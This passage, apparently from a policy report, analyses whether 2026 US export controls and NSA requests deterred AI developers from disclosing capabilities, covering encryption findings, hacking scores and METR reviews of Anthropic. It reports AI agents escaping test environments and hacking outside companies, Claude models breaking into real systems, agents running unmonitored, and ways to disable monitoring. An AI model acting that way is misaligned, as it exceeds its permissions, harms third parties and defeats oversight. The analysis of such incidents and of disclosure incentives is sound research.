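In October, The Information asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and mentioned the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes export controls as one of several executive tools he was prepared to use. He cited the order against Anthropic as proof that the government would act, and questioned companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous.

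Michael was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and was responsible for how developers report incidents. A developer with bad news would therefore be reporting it through a process run by someone who had publicly endorsed export controls as a penalty. He aimed the threat at companies that refuse to cooperate, not those that report problems. But a report may lead officials to make a request that the developer wants to refuse, and the developer can't predict what they will ask for.

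The most obvious lesson for a rival is to do what the White House asks. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Obedience is not the same as honesty, but an obedient developer may tell officials more, as Anthropic's commitments suggest.

A rival would have less reason to conclude that staying silent is safe. The order followed a report from another company, and at least six companies called officials about Fable. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, which raises q, the chance that someone discovers an understatement. A developer might still respond by giving partners and outside testers less access before a launch. Axios doesn't name the other five callers, but a company may be tempted to call Washington if that can get a competitor's product withdrawn.

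The official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release, which gives developers a more direct reason to understate their models' capabilities. A developer whose model scores slightly below that level avoids the delay, and it can influence the score by choosing how hard to push the model in tests. Government testers with early access can limit this by running their own tests, but they may have only a few weeks with a model that its developer has studied for months.

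The loss was modest compared with the hypothetical $30 billion in the earlier example of the decision rule. Suppose a shutdown of a few weeks costs $1 billion. With the other figures unchanged, understating would save the developer 6% × $1 billion, or $60 million on average, but cost it $1.5 billion. Understating wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent the shutdown. A developer would calculate differently if it expected to lose its foreign customers for years, and the letter of 12 June set no limit on how long the controls could last.

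The lack of published rules makes the risk hard to estimate. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government was willing to remove the country's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same agency was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. The agency had also added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global.

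A developer that can't predict which facts will alarm officials can still choose how it describes them. In his case against Anthropic, Sacks cited how the company had talked about Mythos rather than a test score. A rival could avoid giving him similar material and still report the same numbers in its system card.

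## AI discoveries about encryption and the US security agencies

In the second half of 2026, AI companies privately told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption. The public heard about it on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement. According to the text on the NSA's website, American companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos, but this time the developers largely left officials to decide what to tell the public.

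### What the government and the companies have confirmed

The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice it issued alone that day, where it called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. A weakness that poses no immediate threat to bank accounts could still matter a great deal for military secrets that must be kept for decades.

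OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption methods while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the remedy is to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography. This newer kind of encryption rests on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. The companies said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards agency. They are moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, having earlier planned to take several years.

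They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Neither they nor the agencies named an algorithm, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied the flagged methods and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes his analysis and cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

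Cryptographers call a system "broken" if an attack on it is substantially faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best published attack on P-256 takes roughly 2^128 steps. If a new attack needed only 2^100 steps, a figure invented here for illustration, it would be about 268 million times faster, and a cryptographer would call the curve broken. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. Schneier's source could therefore be right, and the agencies could also be right that there is no immediate threat.

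### What reporters say the NSA asked for

The claim that the NSA asked AI companies to stop working on encryption comes from a series of press reports, and the NSA has not publicly confirmed it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists the reports in chronological order. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI was keeping its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. Three days later, The New York Times attributed pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA.

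Axios published the most detailed account of the motive on 6 December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

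VandeHei doesn't identify a source for the request or cite any legal authority for it. The only official he quotes by name is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government in general terms. He also writes that it's unclear whether every company paused. VandeHei approves of the arrangement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking", so he had no obvious reason to make the NSA look overbearing.

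Reuters followed the same day with two anonymous sources. Its story, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules for the future:

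- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result.

The first look resembles the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, except that academics could refuse to take part. Reuters couldn't determine whether the new rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

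The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, in which both companies said they were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. Sam Altman went further on a podcast, saying that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when". The companies were less deferential in the statement, where they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company could consistently let officials decide who may read a finding and still object to halting the research.

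In the most recent report, DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (8 December 2026), the NSA still would not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) uses the word "directed" where Reuters uses "request", and describes the NSA's legal authority as unclear.

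The NSA appears to have no power to order a halt, since the born secret doctrine doesn't apply and no patent secrecy order has been reported. But the Commerce Department could impose export controls again, and Emil Michael endorsed using them as a penalty in October, around the time that Anthropic reportedly paused. A company that lawfully refused the NSA's request could therefore still expect to be penalized.

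### The lattice papers

Anthropic was able to publish other work on encryption. On 30 November it released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. The main result was a relatively fast method for solving certain lattice problems on a future quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method doesn't break the main US post-quantum standards. The panel expected the method to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to those standards.

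OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they reported privately are unrelated to these papers. Many readers confused the two at first, partly because they emerged in the same week. NIST added to the confusion on 3 December by saying it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement seems to refer to the lattice papers and leaves the private discoveries unexplained.

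Because Anthropic published the lattice results, cryptographers outside the company could check the proofs, argue about how serious the results were and tell everyone else. Nobody outside a small circle can do this for the other findings. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke.

The lattice attack threatens no system in use, so officials had much less reason to object to it. Its publication therefore does not show that a developer can avoid state interference by publishing instead of reporting. The papers also raise doubts about the press accounts, since Anthropic released them while its cryptography research was supposedly on hold. Anthropic may have finished the work before October, or the pause may cover only attacks on current encryption. The anonymous source could also have exaggerated.

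### Did reporting lead to the pause?

If VandeHei's sequence of events is right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of disclosure leading to state action. The companies reported a capability, the report alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked them to stop developing it. No company had refused a contract or declined to withdraw a product, so defiance can't explain the government's response here, though it might in Anthropic's earlier disputes.

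The companies could also have stayed silent for a while, because the models were unreleased. Amazon found the bypass in Fable because it could use the model, but no customer or rival could have run the same kind of test on a model that existed only inside OpenAI or Anthropic. In the decision rule for understating, pL was therefore probably well below pH, at least for a few months.

Staying silent would have become riskier after that, because two laboratories had separately found weaknesses. If only one had reported them, officials could have asked the other why its models were so much worse at mathematics, or why it had said nothing. Developers with similar models in effect check one another's honesty, even when outsiders can't see the models.

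The pause also seems to have cost the companies little money, because they earn it by selling access to models, and few customers pay for new attacks on elliptic curves. Their own systems depend on the encryption their researchers had found to be weak, so they gained from a government warning that pushed suppliers and customers to replace it. With a small L and a large B, a developer would report even if it was certain that the NSA would respond with the same request.

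The proposed clearance rule could change that calculation. US AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Such researchers would have a personal reason to avoid the subject or move to a laboratory abroad, whatever the company's policy on reporting. The company could then have less to report, even if it disclosed everything it knew.

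A pause can reduce knowledge even more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to find out what the models can do before release. Reuters' sources don't make clear whether the pause covers such tests. If it does, a developer that complies with the government's request could release a model without knowing that it can attack encryption. The safeguards the companies are adding would reduce the danger, but developers can't easily judge whether a safeguard is strong enough if they haven't measured the ability it is meant to limit.

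VandeHei claims more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He doesn't name the models or explain the reasons, and Fable may be one of them. If he is right about the others, this broader claim would matter more for deterrence, because public cases would understate how often reporting leads to restrictions, and developers would know better than outsiders what to expect after an honest report.

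Still, there is no public sign that the companies have stopped reporting. They confirmed the discoveries in December, after the pauses had reportedly begun, and urged others to act on them. Any later decision to report less would be hard to detect because the reports are private.

### What users and other countries lose

Soghoian mainly objects that a vague warning makes people spend money badly. Engineers who knew that one type of key was weak could replace it first, but if they know only that "some cryptography" is affected, they have to guess or replace everything in a hurry. The government had briefed the internet company Cloudflare, whose head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, which together secure most of the web, are affected. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000,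 would cause outages of its own.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings, which concerned long-term strategy and not an emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but said businesses should adopt the new methods quickly anyway. That advice is sound for almost anything the companies might have found. But calming people would have taken less detail than showing attackers what to do. Officials could have said, for example, whether the attack needs a quantum computer without explaining how it works.

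Foreign governments and companies rely on much of the same encryption. They can follow the public guidance and start replacing that encryption, but those without access to the findings can't judge which of their old messages are at risk. At least one close ally, Britain, may know more. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the country's cybersecurity agency had distinguished the unpublished discoveries from the lattice papers. A government that Washington doesn't trust would have to assume that the NSA knows about a weakness in its communications and may be trying to exploit it, which gives that government a strong reason to look for the weakness with its own AI.

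### How long should the methods stay secret?

The case for keeping the attack secret is strong at first. Most users don't need to know how it works to protect themselves, because the replacement is already available and works the same way whatever the flaw's details. Publishing the method now would mainly help people who want to read other people's messages. Security researchers routinely give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it, and replacing encryption takes much longer than patching an ordinary program.

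It also makes sense to involve the NSA. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. In December, sooner than even the companies had expected, it warned everyone to move quickly off the vulnerable methods. That is some evidence of good faith, since an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had no reason to hurry people. Soghoian, who is very critical of the NSA, concedes that it has been the most useful source of technical information.

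But "until systems are repaired" could mean very different lengths of time. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish in the first half of 2027. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their high-value systems. The survival of 1990s export encryption until 2015 suggests that some private systems will take longer. If secrecy lasts until the slowest user has finished, researchers could wait well over a decade.

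Secrecy also loses value as other laboratories catch up. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause had used up about two thirds of the lead. A foreign laboratory could then rediscover the weaknesses while most American systems were still vulnerable. It would have to look in the right place, but the public warnings have made that easier.

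The NSA has a conflict of interest in deciding how long to wait. It protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, which may be easier while foreigners keep using weak encryption. It was using Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), so it could presumably continue the kind of research it had asked the companies to pause. Nobody without access to classified information knows whether the NSA found these weaknesses before the companies did.

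*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives historical reasons for distrust. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted people's communications while government agencies held copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually dropped it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST later withdrew. Outside researchers are more likely to catch such problems if they can study the systems freely, so Castro favours open research combined with responsible disclosure.

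He doesn't explain how that would work for a flaw that takes years to repair. One option is to publish in stages, naming the affected methods first and releasing the full attack later, on a date that the NSA couldn't extend by itself. Soghoian would brief independent cryptographers, let them speak, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government. NIST doesn't collect foreign intelligence, so it has less to gain from delay, but it would need enough access to the findings to contradict the NSA.

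## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

If the government's actions in 2026 frightened AI developers, they would likely have disclosed less afterwards. The obvious dividing line is 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it is imperfect because the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic in February and other developers may already have grown more careful by June.

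A chill on disclosure could take several forms. A developer might drop a test, publish a system card weeks after the model, or replace a number with a phrase like "similar to earlier models". It might also move findings from public documents into private briefings, as happened with the discoveries about encryption in the autumn. Outside testers might get higher scores than the developer reports, or employees might say that managers told them to play a result down. A company could do any of these things for reasons unrelated to the state, so the pattern of what it withholds matters as much as the amount.

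### Hacking scores before the order

Cyberattack results are the best place to look for a change because they alarmed officials. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected scores from about fifteen hacking tests, many from developers' documents. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, published it on 11 June, the day before the order, so it records what developers were disclosing until then.

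OpenAI's system cards gave scores for exploiting flaws in web applications, for "capture the flag" puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and for attacks on 15 simulated networks. Anthropic reported results on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 percent and the older Opus 4.8 in 16.6 percent. On the same test, Google reported 0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta reported 0 percent for Muse Spark. Irregular told Epoch that different companies' figures on this test are comparable.

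Many scores depend on how many attempts the test allows. In its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while many tests count only one attempt. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it scores 10 percent with one attempt but 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent, with twelve. A developer could make a dangerous model look mediocre by counting fewer attempts, and a reader who saw only the final score wouldn't notice. Innocent changes can also make scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI rebuilt its puzzle tests between its o3 and GPT-5 models, long before the order, so scores from before and after that change need to be treated separately.

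The fairest comparison would therefore use scores on one test, with a fixed number of attempts, from system cards published before and after 12 June. Epoch's figures cover only the period before that date, so they can't show whether developers have reported hacking scores as fully since.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Epoch mainly wanted to find out whether Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do, as many people suspected in April. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Robert Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put himself at "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

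Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Epoch checked each skill separately. For exploits, it combined the test scores into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal based on results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

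The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos probably improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

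Anthropic was right about exploits and may have overstated the rest. Outside measurements are consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos improved on earlier models, especially in multi-stage attacks. According to Epoch, Mythos completed one of the institute's two simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. If Anthropic had been understating the model's capabilities, government testers should have found it more capable than the company said.

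Vague wording also made Mythos sound stronger in at least one case. Anthropic had published a survey suggesting that the model made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. If a later system card dropped such a figure, a reader looking for a chilling effect on disclosure could easily mistake the change for concealment, when it might just reflect higher scientific standards.

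### What came out after June

Anthropic published a lot of unfavorable information about itself in the three months after the order. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the period up to 15 July, two weeks after the government lifted the controls. The report disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, "Model 2", which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Because officials expected to see any model at that level before release, a company trying to avoid attention would have had a strong reason to leave Model 2 out.

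The report contained other embarrassing admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights an eleven-month lapse and notes that Anthropic judged its own safety less favorably than it had in February. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several more, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

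Anthropic had also disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during three tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth case, from January. The first search had missed it, and staff found the transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The evaluator's request raised the chance of discovery, q in the decision rule, even though Anthropic did the searching.

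OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The victims knew, so OpenAI couldn't have kept this quiet for long. Its announcements in September are more informative. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promoted partly for its gains in cybersecurity. Days later, the company announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI would probably not have advertised these advances if it feared being thought too capable.

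These publications show no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed less after June. But they mostly cover accidents, weak safeguards and general ability, so they are only indirect evidence about the hacking and biology scores in system cards. They also show little about Google, which reported a score of zero for Gemini 3 Pro and so had almost nothing to understate.

### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

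Anthropic also showed a private version of its August report to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's reviews give a rare view of what a developer left out.

The first review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), appeared in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They had less confidence in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

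Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic did admit in it that some agents were missed by its monitoring and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company omitted the specific weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This precaution is sensible because a model trained on a list of the gaps could learn to use them. It doesn't hide the problem from the government, because the general admission is what would alarm an official. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions.

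METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

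Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic left the alarming speed-up estimate intact but redacted measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a rival would find useful. If Anthropic had been trying to avoid the state's attention, it would have had more reason to contest the estimate than those details.

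Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private view. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the August report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

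This is the closest Anthropic's published record comes to understatement. The public sentence was probably true, but it gave readers more assurance than the company itself had. A company may prefer to stay below a threshold for many reasons, including the cost of the safeguards it has promised to add once it crosses. The wording doesn't show whether Anthropic was thinking about the US government.

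Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check concerned the company's priorities, not a dangerous ability, and an unflattering result would have worried staff and customers more than export officials.

Redactions became more extensive over the course of METR's 2026 reviews, but this does not necessarily mean that developers became more secretive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. In March, Anthropic had left five passages out of the public version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, according to METR (2026). By November, Anthropic was redacting most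 of the key evidence, but METR was then asking about something more valuable to competitors and had seen far more. Greater access can lead to more redaction, because an evaluator that receives only what a company is willing to publish has nothing to redact.

The quality of disclosure had also been a problem before the order. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. Access has widened since then. Six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and the company cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A developer growing afraid of disclosure would be unlikely to invite evaluators in on those terms.

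METR has its own reason to be tactful, as it acknowledges. Criticizing a company's redactions could cost it access later.

### A decline that began earlier

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the broadest measure of what AI companies publish. The researchers score each company's public information on 100 indicators, from how it builds a model to how people use it. Ten companies took part in the first round, and the highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

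*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. They averaged 40 points, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant drop from the year before. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, that submitted their own reports. The researchers had to compile the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

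That edition came out in December 2025, six months before the order, so it can't measure the order's effect. It shows that transparency was already falling before then. If the next edition shows another drop, the drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to the government. The index also gives equal space to topics such as training data and environmental impact, so a company could lose points on those while publishing everything it knows about cyberattacks.

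Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes disclosure practices mainly to how much each company chooses to value openness, rather than to incentives that affect the whole industry. U.S. companies all face the same federal government, so a general fear of it would not explain why some disclose so much more than others. Fear could still matter for a company that officials already dislike.

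A count of points also doesn't measure how precise a disclosure is. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' statements about safety are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. If that evidence isn't published, a developer can understate a risk without saying anything that a critic could prove wrong.

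### Reasons to sound dangerous

Some incentives encourage developers to publicize dangerous capabilities. A company that says its model can find flaws nobody else has found is also advertising to every business with software to protect. Such warnings may also help with recruitment. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's fights with the government strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it wants to hire. Those fights were mostly over refusals, though, and it is less clear how many engineers a frightening system card attracts.

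Warnings can also help a company obtain the rules it wants. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Mowshowitz (2026) says, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A developer can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose audits, because an audit would let someone else choose which facts reach the state.

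Investors push AI developers both toward and away from disclosure. Soon after the order, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on selling their best models worldwide. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone investing in something powerful enough to scare people should have expected the government to take an interest. A company about to sell shares might therefore want its models to seem less threatening.

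Securities law makes it risky for a company to hide a model's hacking ability from investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement omits an important fact needed to keep it from misleading them, even if the company acted in good faith. The June order gave developers a reason to hide such an ability, but it probably also made hiding it riskier by widening what counts as important, because investors now know that the ability can lead the government to stop a model's sale.

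Anthropic risks little by including a broad list of dangers in its prospectus. Any frontier developer could write that AI might kill everyone, and the sentence doesn't reveal what a particular model can do. Mowshowitz found that the document "repeats a lot". Specific warnings are more useful, and courts sometimes require them. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting security flaws as only a possibility when it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model can break into a bank shouldn't tell investors only that future models might be able to.

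### Calls for a slowdown

Developers and their staff became more openly alarmed in the second half of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. OpenAI helped write the petition, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. On 4 June, eight days before the order, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause.

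OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He complained that they were racing, but Axios quotes nothing from him or the other insiders about managers hiding results from the government.

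These people were asking the state to restrain them, which doesn't fit well with the theory that fear of the state keeps developers quiet. The administration's answer, from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. That answer may have made it easier to speak, because employees risk little by asking for a slowdown that the government opposes.

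A general warning is also less risky for a company than a specific admission. If Altman says that AI is becoming too powerful, any new rule will probably apply to his competitors as well, but if OpenAI reports that one of its models can do something no other model can, officials may restrict that model alone. So if fear of government action discourages disclosure, companies would first withhold facts about particular systems, and they could do so even as their executives' speeches became more frightening.

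### How to tell fear of the state from other motives

Developers withhold information for at least four reasons, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Reason | What a developer would hide | When it would disclose more |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Methods and signs of progress that rivals could use | When rivals have caught up, or in confidence to officials |
| Liability | Accidents with victims, and proof that it knew of a danger | When a law protects those who report |
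| Attackers | Details of flaws and how to exploit them | After someone has repaired the flaws |
| Fear of the state | Abilities that might provoke officials, including from officials | When state action looks less likely |

Competition is a good explanation for the redactions in METR's study of research speed. The missing details of Anthropic's monitoring most closely match the concern about attackers, which in this case could be future models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about their encryption findings before they told the public, the opposite of what one would expect if they feared the state.

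A researcher could test more directly whether fear reduced disclosure by comparing reports on different subjects. The June order concerned cyberattacks, so if it frightened developers, their reports on hacking should have lost more detail than their reports on biological weapons. Competition would not obviously cause that difference. Nuclear results would not help because secrecy law already keeps them out of system cards.

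Scores just below an official threshold would also be grounds for suspicion. If officials reviewed any model that reached Mythos 5's 36.7 percent on CyScenarioBench, and developers reported 34 or 35 percent for several later models, those developers might be aiming to avoid review. The suspicion would be stronger if outside testers got 50 percent from the same models with the same number of attempts. Officials haven't published any such threshold, which makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it.

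Comparing companies would also help. Anthropic has more reason to fear the administration than developers that are on good terms with it or based outside the United States. If Anthropic's hacking reports shrank after June while theirs didn't, fear would be a plausible explanation, although Anthropic might also have changed its policy for its share offering. Internal messages would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The emails in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon showed what officials were thinking, and a lawsuit over a system card could produce similar evidence about a developer.

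## Reporting systems that protect those who report

Pilots, factory owners and exporters sometimes have to decide whether to tell the government something that could cost them a licence or a large fine. Governments that want to hear from them have tried several kinds of protection:

- A separate recipient collects the reports, so the agency that can punish people doesn't hold them.
- Confidentiality keeps the report, or the reporter's name, from the public and from rivals.
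- A use limitation is a legal rule restricting what the recipient may do with a report.
- A safe harbour removes or reduces the penalty for people who report under stated conditions.
- Limits on the response, such as advance notice or compensation, apply when the government has to act on a report anyway.

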